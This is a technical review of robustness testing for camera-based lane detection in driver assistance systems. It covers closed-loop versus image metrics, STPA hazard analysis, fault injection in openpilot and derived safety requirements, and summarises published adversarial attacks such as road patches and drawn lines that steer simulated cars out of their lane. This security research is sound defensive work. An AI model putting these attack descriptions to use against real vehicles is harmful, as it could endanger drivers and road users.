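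*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives a structural reason for such disagreements. Recorded images show the positions that an expert driver reached, whereas a network that steers has to handle the positions its own errors lead to. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a similar problem with systems that plan a whole path. Their average distance from the recorded path did not correlate significantly with their driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43), though with so few systems this result cannot rule out a link. A score that also takes safety into account correlated strongly with driving performance across eight systems, although some systems ranked differently on the two measures.

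Software designed to cope with uncertain lane lines can also pass on a detection error. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, traced the effect of a Dirty Road Patch through a version of openpilot that still used lane lines. Its planner combined the lines with a driving path predicted by the same network, and gave the path more weight when confidence in the lines was low. As the car approached the patch, confidence in both lines dropped and the planner switched to the predicted path, which the patch had also bent. The car strayed more than a metre and returned to its lane only after passing the patch. A fallback that uses the same image gives little protection here. But confidence dropped before the car began to deviate, so the drop could have triggered a warning.

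### Four networks under three attacks

In 2021, Sato and Chen compared image scores with driving results for SCNN, UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT, all trained on TuSimple. They attacked the networks with a white-box Dirty Road Patch, a black-box version of it, and a single drawn line found by black-box search. With every attack, they tried to shift the average sideways position of all detected lines, weighted by their probability.

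The image test used 30 TuSimple clips, each attacked once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 60 scenarios. It scored only the two lines of the car's own lane. The table shows accuracy.

| Network | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
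| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

The driving test used 20 recorded motorway drives, again with attacks in both directions, for 40 scenarios. The detected lines went to openpilot's controller, and the rest of the simulation worked as in the Dirty Road Patch study. An attack succeeded if it moved the car more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, compared with the same drive without the attack. A car that starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane touches the line after moving that far. The "no attack" column shows how often the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path.

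| Network | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

LaneATT, the best network in most of the image tests, was the easiest, or tied for the easiest, to drive off course. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate without an attack, was the hardest to drive off course. Sato and Chen conclude that the usual scores can give a false sense of robustness.

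The reversal is less complete than they suggest. Under the white-box patch, UltraFast's accuracy was 22 points below SCNN's, but their success rates in driving differed by one scenario out of 40. The two tests also used different footage and patch widths. PolyLaneNet's bias towards straight lines also helps it on a straight motorway.

Sato and Chen raise a larger doubt by testing attacks optimised against one network on another, counting a deviation in either direction as a success. Drawn lines optimised against PolyLaneNet succeeded against it in 48 percent of scenarios, while those optimised against LaneATT succeeded against it in 90 percent. With the most effective set of lines for each network, the success rates are 95 percent for LaneATT, 93 for UltraFast, 90 for PolyLaneNet and 83 for SCNN. Much of PolyLaneNet's apparent robustness therefore came from the optimisation failing to find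 more effective lines.

Test results also depend on the definition of failure. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a car fails the lane-keeping test if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre line for two seconds outside intersections. A car that swerves by 1.2 metres and returns within 1.5 seconds passes this test but fails Sato and Chen's, while a car that drives steadily 0.6 metres off centre fails this test but passes theirs.

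### Scores based on lateral deviation

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed two scores that take steering into account. End-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the car's largest distance from the lane centre in a closed-loop run:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ| over t ≤ T.

Lₜ is the sideways position of the car, Cₜ that of the lane centre, and T is 20 frames, or one second. Calculating this for every image during training would take too long. Per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD) therefore uses the detected lines for one steering decision only, then lets the simulated car follow the true lane centre:

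PSLD = (1/Tₚ) max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ| over 1 ≤ t ≤ Tₚ,

where L̃ₜ is the simulated position and Tₚ is 10 frames in the main results.

Sato and Chen labelled 100 one-second clips and ran the same four networks on them, with and without a white-box patch.

| Network | Accuracy, clean → attack | E2E-LD, clean → attack |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.58 m |
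| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 → 0.51 | 0.21 → 0.72 m |

On clean images, PolyLaneNet was 15 points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car just as close to the lane centre. Under attack, it had the smallest deviation despite its low accuracy. Ranking different networks by accuracy can therefore mislead about how well they keep the car in its lane.

Sato and Chen also calculated correlations across the clips for each network. In ordinary driving, accuracy's correlation with E2E-LD was between −0.57 and −0.65, which means that the car tended to deviate less when the network was more accurate. Sato and Chen mistakenly interpret the negative values as a sign that better accuracy may have made driving worse. Ignoring the sign, accuracy's average correlation of 0.60 is about as strong as PSLD's 0.59. Under attack, accuracy is no longer a useful predictor of deviation,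 with correlations from −0.27 to 0.08, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for PSLD.

The figures for PSLD under attack are probably too favourable. To calculate them, Sato and Chen first simulated the attacked drive up to each frame, so the car's starting position already included much of the deviation that PSLD was supposed to predict.

Even when measured in metres on the ground, the average distance between predicted and true lines had a correlation of only 0.41 with E2E-LD in ordinary driving and 0.29 under attack. Sato and Chen attribute this to distant points, which have large errors but little effect on steering. *EPSM* (2025) also averages near and far errors, so its lane score may share this weakness. However, it adds ratings for detection range and, if the detected lane extends into an oncoming one, for the speed of a possible collision.

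### Attacks that fail on the whole vehicle

Tests of a single component can also exaggerate the danger. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined patches that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 metres away and used the measured detection rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. Five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of 5 to 71 percent against the detector alone, but the simulated car never drove past the stop line. The attacks worked poorly at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

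The simulation dropped detections at random, which makes tracking easier. If a detector independently misses each frame with a probability of 71 percent, the chance of 20 misses in a row is about 0.1 percent. Real misses tend to cluster because successive images look alike. Wang and colleagues also redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and tracking, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks therefore failed because they were weak, and their failure doesn't prove that the car was robust. A tracker can also store a sign's position, but lane centring needs new lane-line positions throughout the drive, so it tolerates missed detections less well.

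Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in simulated driving. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three. Patches designed to steer the car changed the path predicted by the networks in two agents, TCP and NEAT, but did not change the steering enough to take the car out of its lane. Both agents have a rule that steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the predicted path points too far from it. After the team disabled this rule, the attack drove TCP out of its lane. NEAT still made the correct turn, probably because of its PID controller, which bases steering on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The team found that TCP's GPS rule alone prevents steering attacks at 30 percent or more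 of locations in the test town.

A lane-centring system that relies on one camera lacks this protection. The attacks also covered only two locations and did not account for the rules or controllers, so a better-informed attacker might do more.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports measurements on a small robot following a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each attack had ten runs, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The average steering deviation, on the robot's own scale, was 0.02 in normal driving, 0.27 with false lane lines projected on the ground and 0.42 with PGD. Delaying or dropping frames cut the frame rate by about 75 percent but produced deviations of only 0.07 and 0.08.

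The low speed explains part of that last result. At 7.5 frames per second, the robot moves at most 27 centimetres between frames, while a car at 30 metres per second would move 4 metres. The PGD result is hard to interpret because the attack consisted mostly of strong noise. With the stated settings, it started from a random change of up to 57 brightness levels, and its ten optimisation steps could add at most about 6. The experiments show that altered images and projected lines affect the steering of a real vehicle, but they did not measure lane departures.

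### Drivers, emergency braking and command checks

If a false lane affects the steering, the driver or another safety system may still prevent an accident. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tests this with openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator. The researchers directly altered the network's output for the desired path curvature, the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, or both, by amounts taken from earlier patch attacks. They ran each type of attack 120 times across six traffic scenarios, and without any intervention every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each intervention prevented.

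| Intervention | Curvature | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a 2.5-second reaction time | 48% | 40% | 69% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 41% | 100% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with altered data | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Driver and command check | 46% | 45% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and braking with its own sensor | 53% | 100% | 52% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor. It also prevented some lane departures, but only because every scenario had a vehicle ahead and the car braked for it before leaving the lane. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered it. The command check blocks only values outside a safe range, such as acceleration above 2 metres per second squared, so it can let the car follow a false bend that needs only ordinary steering.

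When the attack altered both values, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver with all the other protections. The researchers attribute this to emergency braking, which took priority over the driver. But the driver and the command check prevented only 38 percent of accidents without braking and 52 percent with it. The drop therefore appeared when the command check was added, and the researchers do not explain why.

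A driver with a reaction time of one second prevented 78 percent of the accidents caused by false curvature, compared with 40 percent for a driver with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds. Together, the driver, the command check and braking on altered data prevented 47 percent of these accidents, but only 18 percent when road friction was reduced by 75 percent.

These rates depend on the favourable assumption that the simulated driver steers back after a lane departure warning or when the predicted distance to a line falls below 0.5 metres. The curvature attack left the estimated lane lines intact, but a real patch could also displace them, which might prevent the warning. The study also starts from an error that has already occurred, so it does not show how often a patch would cause one. Even without attacks, Openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs.

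### Choosing between image tests and driving tests

Lane departure warning does not steer, so its output does not change the next image. Tests on recorded images are therefore sufficient for this function, as long as they use whole sequences and include the tracker. These tests also take little effort to run, which makes them useful for finding harmful perturbations and comparing versions of the same network.

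Image tests are sufficient for a steering function only if engineers have already established how large an error the car can tolerate. If the car stays in its lane under every sequence of errors up to some limit, the tests only need to show that errors stay below that limit. The tests should measure errors in metres on the ground, over the distance the controller uses.

Closed-loop tests are necessary when some errors exceed the limit, or when the safety argument relies on the tracker, the driver or emergency braking to absorb them. They are also necessary for frozen and delayed frames, and for attacks that account for the car's movement. To save time, engineers can record the network's errors on perturbed footage and feed them into a driving simulation. They must keep the errors in their original order, because random misses are easier for a tracker to bridge. Recorded errors do not change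 as the car moves, so cases close to the limit need a full simulation with new images.

Simulations omit many real driving conditions. In Sato and Chen's tests, the car kept its recorded speed and no other vehicle reacted to its swerves. Their motion model ignored the car's mass, tyre stiffness and air resistance. Wong and colleagues switched off the lighting on their patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours. In the openpilot study, changing the lighting disrupted normal driving, so the researchers varied only road grip. Their simulated driver followed fixed rules. A digitally inserted pattern does not pass through a real lens and image signal processor. A manufacturer should therefore repeat some simulated runs on a test track, especially those where the car barely stayed in its lane, because a small modelling error could reverse the result.

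## From hazard analysis to test requirements

Before running image or driving tests, engineers must decide which perturbations to apply and how much error to accept. They can work out both by starting from the accident they want to prevent and tracing its possible causes back to the camera image. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that does this by treating safety as a control problem. In STPA, a car becomes dangerous when a controller gives an unsafe command or withholds a necessary one, whether or not any component is broken. This suits lane detection because false lines can appear without any malfunction.

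### From a crash to a test

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied STPA and two older methods to a generic lane-centring system for NHTSA. The path from accident to test has five steps:

1. *Loss.* The analysts name the outcome to prevent, in this case a crash.
2. *Hazard.* They list the states of the car that could lead to a crash. Their five hazards include leaving the lane because the system steers too little and leaving it because the system steers too much.
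3. *Unsafe command.* For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to get its strength, timing or duration wrong. They found 48 unsafe control actions, 11 of which concern the system's steering command.
4. *Causal scenario.* They search every component and connection for possible causes. They found 1,005, of which 656 could lead to an unsafe steering command.
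5. *Test.* Engineers recreate a cause in circumstances that make the command unsafe.

One proposed test addresses the hazard of too much steering. The tester swaps the signals for the left and right lane lines while the car follows its lane at 40 to 100 kilometres per hour on an undivided road with pedestrians. The car passes if it detects the fault and stays in its lane, or if it changes to a safe state suited to the fault. But a controller that only averages the two lines would not react, because swapping them leaves the midline where it was. Engineers therefore have to adapt a generic list of tests to the software in their own car.

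The analysis also assigns each hazard an ISO 26262 automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Too much steering received a D, the most demanding level, in every case. Too little steering received a B if the system keeps the driver attentive and a D if it does not. These levels determine how rigorous the engineering must be, but not how far a detected lane line may be from the actual marking.

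Becker, Yount and colleagues concentrated on electronic malfunctions and left perception errors out of their main analysis, although one of their additional requirements is to detect problems such as ghost markings and skid marks. STPA can also cover perception errors. A guard-rail shadow, a Dirty Road Patch and a stuck sensor column can all cause the same unsafe command, a turn towards a false lane, so the analysis should consider all three as possible causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys how researchers have applied and modified STPA for systems that contain neural networks.

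STPA also identifies the circumstances in which a perturbation matters. Losing both lines for half a second is usually harmless on a straight road but may not be at the start of a bend, so testing only on straight roads would miss the danger. STPA does not supply the pass mark, and several limits in the NHTSA analysis are still marked "TBD", including the time allowed for calculating a steering correction.

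### The 2018 fault-injection study

In an early experiment, *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) used STPA to decide where and when to inject faults into openpilot 0.4.2. The simulated car followed another vehicle at an initial speed of 60 miles per hour. They altered camera images, lane positions, radar data and the readings of the car's own sensors, then counted how often the car came too close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

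The results are now mainly of historical interest because the team tested a substitute for openpilot's lane-detection network, whose code was not public. The substitute represented small blocks of the image by the directions of their edges, and a network with a single hidden layer of 10 nodes classified each block by whether it contained a lane marking. An edge filter and a clustering step then separated the left line from the right one. The simulator shifted recorded road images horizontally to imitate the car's sideways movement.

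In the guided runs, a fault began when the car entered a state the STPA had identified as dangerous, such as closing in on a vehicle less than two to three seconds ahead, and stopped when the car left that state. In the random runs, the fault began at an arbitrary moment and lasted until the end of the run. The table shows how many of the faults that took effect led to a hazard.

| Fault | Guided injection | Random injection |
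|---|---|---|
| Rain | 130 of 140 (93%) | 135 of 200 (68%) |
| Higher contrast | 78 of 139 (56%) | 87 of 200 (44%) |
| Mud or snow on the camera | 72 of 140 (51%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Falling snow | 57 of 140 (41%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| Fog | 0 of 139 | 1 of 200 |
| Higher brightness | 0 of 140 | 1 of 200 |
| Blur | 0 of 126 | 1 of 180 |
| Random errors in the lane positions | 539 of 540 (99.8%) | 470 of 600 (78%) |

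Brightness and contrast changes had different effects because the strongest brightness change would leave the line visible, as in the earlier glare example, while the strongest contrast change would erase it. The brightness change added 100 to every pixel. The contrast change multiplied every pixel by three, which would raise both paint at 180 and asphalt at 90 to the maximum of 255. The detector also normalised its edge measurements to make them insensitive to lighting, which probably helped it in fog. A modern network might rank these faults differently.

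Across all fault types, 35.8 percent of the guided faults that took effect led to a hazard, compared with 29.0 percent of the random ones. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guidance gives better coverage of hazards, and call for larger experiments. But a third of the guided faults never took effect, because the car did not enter the required state. In 5,640 runs with each method, guided injection produced 1,316 hazards and random injection 1,634. For the four harmful image faults, the two methods produced almost equal numbers of hazards. The guided method therefore produced no more hazards per run, although the random faults had an advantage because they lasted longer.

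The triggers were also poorly suited to lane keeping. The published table of dangerous states covers acceleration and braking, and defines those states by the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. The car's distance from a lane line and the start of a bend would be more relevant triggers for a steering fault. The later bit-flip tests on openpilot considered the distance to a line, but rule-based timing still added little.

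The study's more lasting result is that the software gave no alert in 31 percent of the guided runs that ended in a hazard and in 54 percent of the random ones. A hazard analysis should therefore treat a missing warning as a separate failure, and testers should check for it.

### The York lane-centring requirements

Engineers still have to turn a tolerable crash rate into a minimum test score for the network. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), 19 practitioners from five companies described difficulty breaking down and quantifying requirements. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) argues that safety cases for automated driving lack a step connecting system-level safety requirements to the performance of the system's perception components.

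In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York attempt that step for lane centring. They consider a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The table lists the main limits, from the whole system down to the network, and shows whether a reader can recalculate each one from the published argument.

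| Quantity | Limit | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaving the safe area | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | A target, not a result |
| Perception failure | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | No |
| Lateral error | 0.66 m, for no more than 143 consecutive frames | No |
| Extrapolation without new detections | 0.94 s | No |
| Share of wrong outputs | 0.027 | Yes, but with probabilities above 1 |
| Accuracy | At least 0.889 | No |
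| Share of outputs with no line | 0.798 | Yes, if outputs are independent |
| Recall | Above 0.910 | No |
| Precision | Above 0.995 | No |
| Mean squared error of detected lines | Below 0.66 m | Copied from the lateral limit, in the wrong unit |

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper, so "no" means that another manufacturer could not adapt the limit to a different car or lane, not that the limit is wrong.

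The lateral limit is at least plausible. A centred car has 0.95 metres of clearance on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres for everything else, including imperfect steering. That may not be enough. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* reports that openpilot came within 7 centimetres of a lane line in one scenario without any attack.

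The time limit is set in frames, but the requirement does not specify a frame rate, so its length in seconds is unclear. Elsewhere the case study equates 0.94 seconds with 94 inputs, which implies 100 frames per second and makes 143 frames 1.43 seconds. At 20 frames per second, an error could last more than seven seconds. The requirement also sets no upper limit on the size of an error that lasts less than 143 frames. The Dirty Road Patch needed about 0.9 seconds on average to push a car past its deviation threshold, so an attack of that kind could succeed without violating the requirement.

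The limit on extrapolation has a similar problem. In 0.94 seconds the car travels 29 metres. If the tracker assumes a straight road and the car is entering a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane curves away by 29²/(2 × 500) = 0.84 metres, which exceeds 0.66 metres. A tracker that uses the curvature from a map could do better, but then the requirement should specify such a tracker.

### From a failure rate to an accuracy

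The most important calculation converts the permitted failure probability into a permitted share of wrong outputs. Because errors tend to persist from frame to frame, the York team assumes that an error becomes 1.05 times more likely with each frame, and requires the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The published limit of 0.027 follows if p is the probability of an error in the first frame and all 143 frames have to be wrong:

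p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The factors are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. But 1.05 to the power of 143 is about 1,070, so with p = 0.027 the factors pass 1 at the 76th frame and the last one is about 28. Capping them at 1 in the same equation gives p = 0.24. The mistake therefore makes the limit stricter than the model requires, but that does not make the limit safe, because the case study has no measurements to support the growth factor.

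The tolerable error rate depends almost entirely on how long errors persist. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a network could be wrong in 86 percent of frames and still meet the target. If every error lasted for all 143 frames, it could be wrong in only 6 frames out of 10 billion.

The time units do not match either. An hour at 100 frames per second contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch is allowed a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the limit for perception.

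An error share of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the case study requires only 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. It justifies the lower figure by citing protective features elsewhere in the car and validation results, but doesn't show how they lead to 0.889. It still uses 0.027 as the limit on errors when deriving recall and precision. A network with an accuracy of 0.90 would therefore meet the accuracy requirement but exceed this error limit.

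An invented example shows why accuracy is the wrong quantity to specify by itself. Suppose a network is wrong in 11.1 percent of frames, and each wrong frame has a 95 percent chance of being followed by another. Errors then last 20 frames on average, or 0.2 seconds. The probability that a given stretch of 143 frames is entirely wrong is

0.111 × 0.95¹⁴² ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁵,

about 130,000 times the permitted value, although the network's accuracy is exactly 0.889. A tester should therefore record how long errors last, which ordinary benchmarks do not report.

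Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some errors do not fit a probability model, because a blind spot in the network can produce an error every time a particular input occurs. They require developers to remove such repeatable failures instead of assigning them a rate, and to restart the safety process if validation reveals one. If a perturbation test shows that a guard-rail shadow misleads the network whenever the sun is at a certain height, that is a repeatable failure, and good results on other roads cannot offset it.

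### Recall, precision and position

The limit of 0.798 applies to outputs that contain no line, whether or not a marking was present. It equals the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it assumes that outputs are independent. However, the case study treats errors as persistent in its calculation for wrong outputs, and using the growth factor from that calculation here would reduce the limit to about 0.08.

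Together, the limits of 0.027 and 0.798 allow a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the published recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 must depend on something else. The published values also conflict with the limit on errors on a motorway, where almost every frame contains markings, because a recall of 0.910 means missing 9 percent of the lines, more than three times the permitted share of errors.

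The limit on position is also flawed, because it is given as 0.66 metres and a mean squared error is in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, two lines that are both 0.8 metres too far left would pass with an error of 0.64 square metres, even though the midline would also be off by 0.8 metres. Squaring the lateral limit gives 0.44 square metres, and the lines would fail under that limit. A simpler requirement would limit the midline error in metres over the distance the controller uses.

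The study also sets a threshold of 30 centimetres to keep debris and fragments of paint from counting as lane lines. The threshold would not have excluded a long shadow or the stickers in the Tesla study, which averaged 93 centimetres.

Shahbeigi and colleagues classify a line detected too close to the car as more dangerous than one detected too far away. This ranking is doubtful for a controller that follows the midline. In Sato and Chen's example, the system picked a line that was too far away, which moved the midline by 1.8 metres.

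The format of the requirements is more useful than the numbers. Each requirement includes a context, a condition, a metric, a threshold, a number of inputs, a probability of failure and a confidence level. A manufacturer that fills in all seven cannot use an average score to hide poor results, and a reviewer can see which value lacks support.

### Robustness as performance in every condition

The York team divides the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), each a subset with particular conditions, such as a motorway in sunshine or the same motorway in rain. The network has to meet the same performance requirements in each POD, and the team does not write separate requirements for robustness. Engineers start with a single POD, change one relevant attribute at a time, and continue until the PODs together cover the whole ODD.

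Applying the minimum recall to each POD separately prevents good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones in rare conditions. Suppose 95 percent of the test frames show sunshine and 5 percent show rain, and the network's recall is 0.95 in sunshine and 0.40 in rain. Its overall recall is 0.92, which meets a minimum of 0.91, but the network fails in the rain POD. The drawback is that every POD needs enough test data of its own.

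To keep the number of PODs manageable, engineers leave out attributes that do not affect the network and record each omission. Each omission also needs evidence. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that air temperature might be left out, but sensor temperature can affect the colours of dark images.

### Limiting the combinations

Camera faults and environmental conditions can combine in more ways than any team can test. Situation coverage, a method for testing robots and vehicles, divides the possible situations into a grid and measures how many cells the tests reach. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses such grids to define PODs for a degraded camera.

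They list 22 factors, such as lens scratches, low light and an unstable power supply, and give each one two or three states. They sort the factors into five groups, build a grid for each group and remove combinations that make no sense. Each remaining row becomes a POD.

| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
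| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Electromagnetic interference | 24 |

The total is 252 situations. Combining the five grids would give about 81 million, so keeping the groups separate accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Removing senseless combinations shortened only the usage grid, from 144 rows to 108. Because a scratched lens and low light belong to different groups, no situation combines them, although headlights shining on a scratched lens at night are an obvious danger. A manufacturer could add a set of tests in which every pair of states occurs at least once. With 22 factors, this takes only a few dozen tests, because each test covers 231 pairs.

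The grids have other gaps that matter for lane detection. They exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not change the image content, so they do not cover delayed frames. They also omit surface reflections, which were among the most harmful illusions in LanEvil++. They classify malicious attacks only as present or absent, so a small pixel change and a 36-metre road patch fall in the same cell.

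The definition of severity can also be circular. If a lens scratch is rated "low" when the network tolerates it and "high" when it impairs detection, no network can pass at the high level, and improving the network would change the rating of the same scratch. A better scale would use the scratch's size and position, or the contrast it removes.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues present a proposal and report no network tests. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) noted that researchers had hardly measured whether situation coverage finds faults. A full grid therefore shows that engineers considered each listed situation, but not that the list is complete or that the tests would reveal a weakness.

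### Five perturbations traced to a pass mark

The table at the end of this section illustrates these methods by applying them to one perturbation of each kind. Its limits are not recommendations. It uses the York car and lane, where the clearance is 0.95 metres on each side. Reserving 0.3 metres of that for ordinary steering errors leaves 0.65 metres for the effect of a perturbation.

This distance also determines the time limits. If the lines disappear and the tracker extrapolates a straight road into a 500-metre bend, the error reaches 0.65 metres after 25 metres, or 0.8 seconds. If the image freezes, the car may also have a heading error that the software cannot detect. A heading error of one degree reduces the limit to 0.6 seconds.

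Both limits are far shorter than the average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds assumed in the Dirty Road Patch study, so a warning alone is not enough to pass. The car needs another source of information, such as a second camera or a detailed map, to stay in its lane until the driver takes over.

For the turned camera, the test measures the midline 31 metres ahead, where the car will be in one second. At that distance, an uncorrected turn of 1.2 degrees causes the full 0.65 metres of allowed error. The test therefore has to include larger turns to show whether the calibration software corrects or rejects them.

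| Perturbation and cause | Hazard | Severity range | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image: a knock has turned the camera | Car steers towards a displaced lane | Turns of 0 to 3 degrees | Midline error 31 m ahead, after calibration | At most 0.65 m, or the system refuses to engage |
| Sensor noise: unlit road at night | Car loses the lines and runs wide in a bend | 2,000 down to 50 electrons per pixel, simulated in raw images | Longest period without correct lines | At most 0.8 s |
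| Environmental illusion: shadow of a guard rail | Car steers towards a false line | Sun 9 to 37 degrees above the horizon, faint to dark shadow | Largest lateral deviation in a closed-loop test | At most 0.65 m in every run |
| Adversarial input: patch on the road | Car steers towards a false lane | 12 to 36 m long, attacker knows the network and its defences | Largest lateral deviation in a closed-loop test | At most 0.65 m under the strongest attack found |
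| Camera fault: frozen image | Car follows an outdated lane | Freezes of 0.1 to 3 s, on straights and entering bends | Largest lateral deviation and time to detection | At most 0.65 m, with a fallback active within 0.6 s |

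## What robustness results prove in a safety case

Manufacturers use test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AMLAS for building such an argument around a machine-learning component. The argument's main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on further claims or on evidence such as a test report. Engineers record assumptions next to the claims that depend on them, so a reviewer can question them one at a time.

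For a lane detector, the main claim might be that perturbations of the camera image will not make the car leave its lane more often than the safety target allows. Good test results support this claim only if five premises hold.

| Premise | Main objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover every perturbation that matters | Nobody can list everything that happens on a road | Long road trials in which the listed perturbations explain every failure |
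| The severity levels match reality | A software setting has no physical meaning | Physical measurements, and similar network errors on real and simulated images |
| The metric tracks the hazard | A network can score well and still steer badly | Closed-loop tests that relate the metric to lateral deviation |
| The sample is large and independent enough | Frames from one drive largely repeat each other | A confidence limit based on separate roads and drives |
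| The tested network is the deployed one | Compression, new hardware and updates change the output | The same tests on the car's own computer after every change |

### Perturbations and severities

A hazard analysis produces a list of perturbations but cannot show that the list is complete. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues faced this problem with a simpler component, a Porsche classifier that uses tyre noise to detect whether the road is dry. They listed the properties of tyres, roads and surroundings that affect the sound, and found too many combinations to test. Experts shortened the list, for example by including only the smallest and largest tyres. The team then drove on test tracks and public roads, looked for anomalies that the listed properties could not explain, and used those anomalies to extend the list.

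A lane-detection team can use the failures from its road trials to estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. Suppose the trials produce 200 failures, and 10 of them have a cause that appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts that chance at about 10/200, or 5 percent.

The severity of an augmentation needs separate evidence, because a realistic image does not guarantee a realistic response from the network. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small networks to steer a simulated car and tried to reproduce the simulator's fog with the standard formula for contrast loss. The formula accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the road area of the images, but the networks reacted far more strongly to the fog it produced than to the simulator's own. A tester should therefore compare the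 network's errors on real and simulated fog as well as the images.

### The metric and the deployed network

Image scores can rank networks differently from driving tests, and a loosely worded requirement can hide dangerous errors even when the metric seems suitable. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a network must detect stop signs in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of one. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a network can pass while missing one sign in 20 completely, as long as it finds the others in every frame. The example also allows a false stop sign in up to 1 percent of frames, which at 20 frames per second is one every five seconds on average. Whether either limit is adequate therefore depends on what the tracking software does with the detections.

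The network in the car may also differ from the one engineers tested. Paterson and colleagues describe a network developed with one software library and deployed with a lighter one that stores the weights at lower precision. Rounding changes the weights slightly, so a predicted lane line that was barely within tolerance may move outside it. They address this by repeating the verification tests on the deployment hardware for the first release and every update.

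### How much a run without failures proves

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The York case study on lane centring requires that the car leave its safe area less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Demonstrating this by driving would take 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 470 million hours. If engineers change the network, they also need to justify counting the hours driven with the old version.

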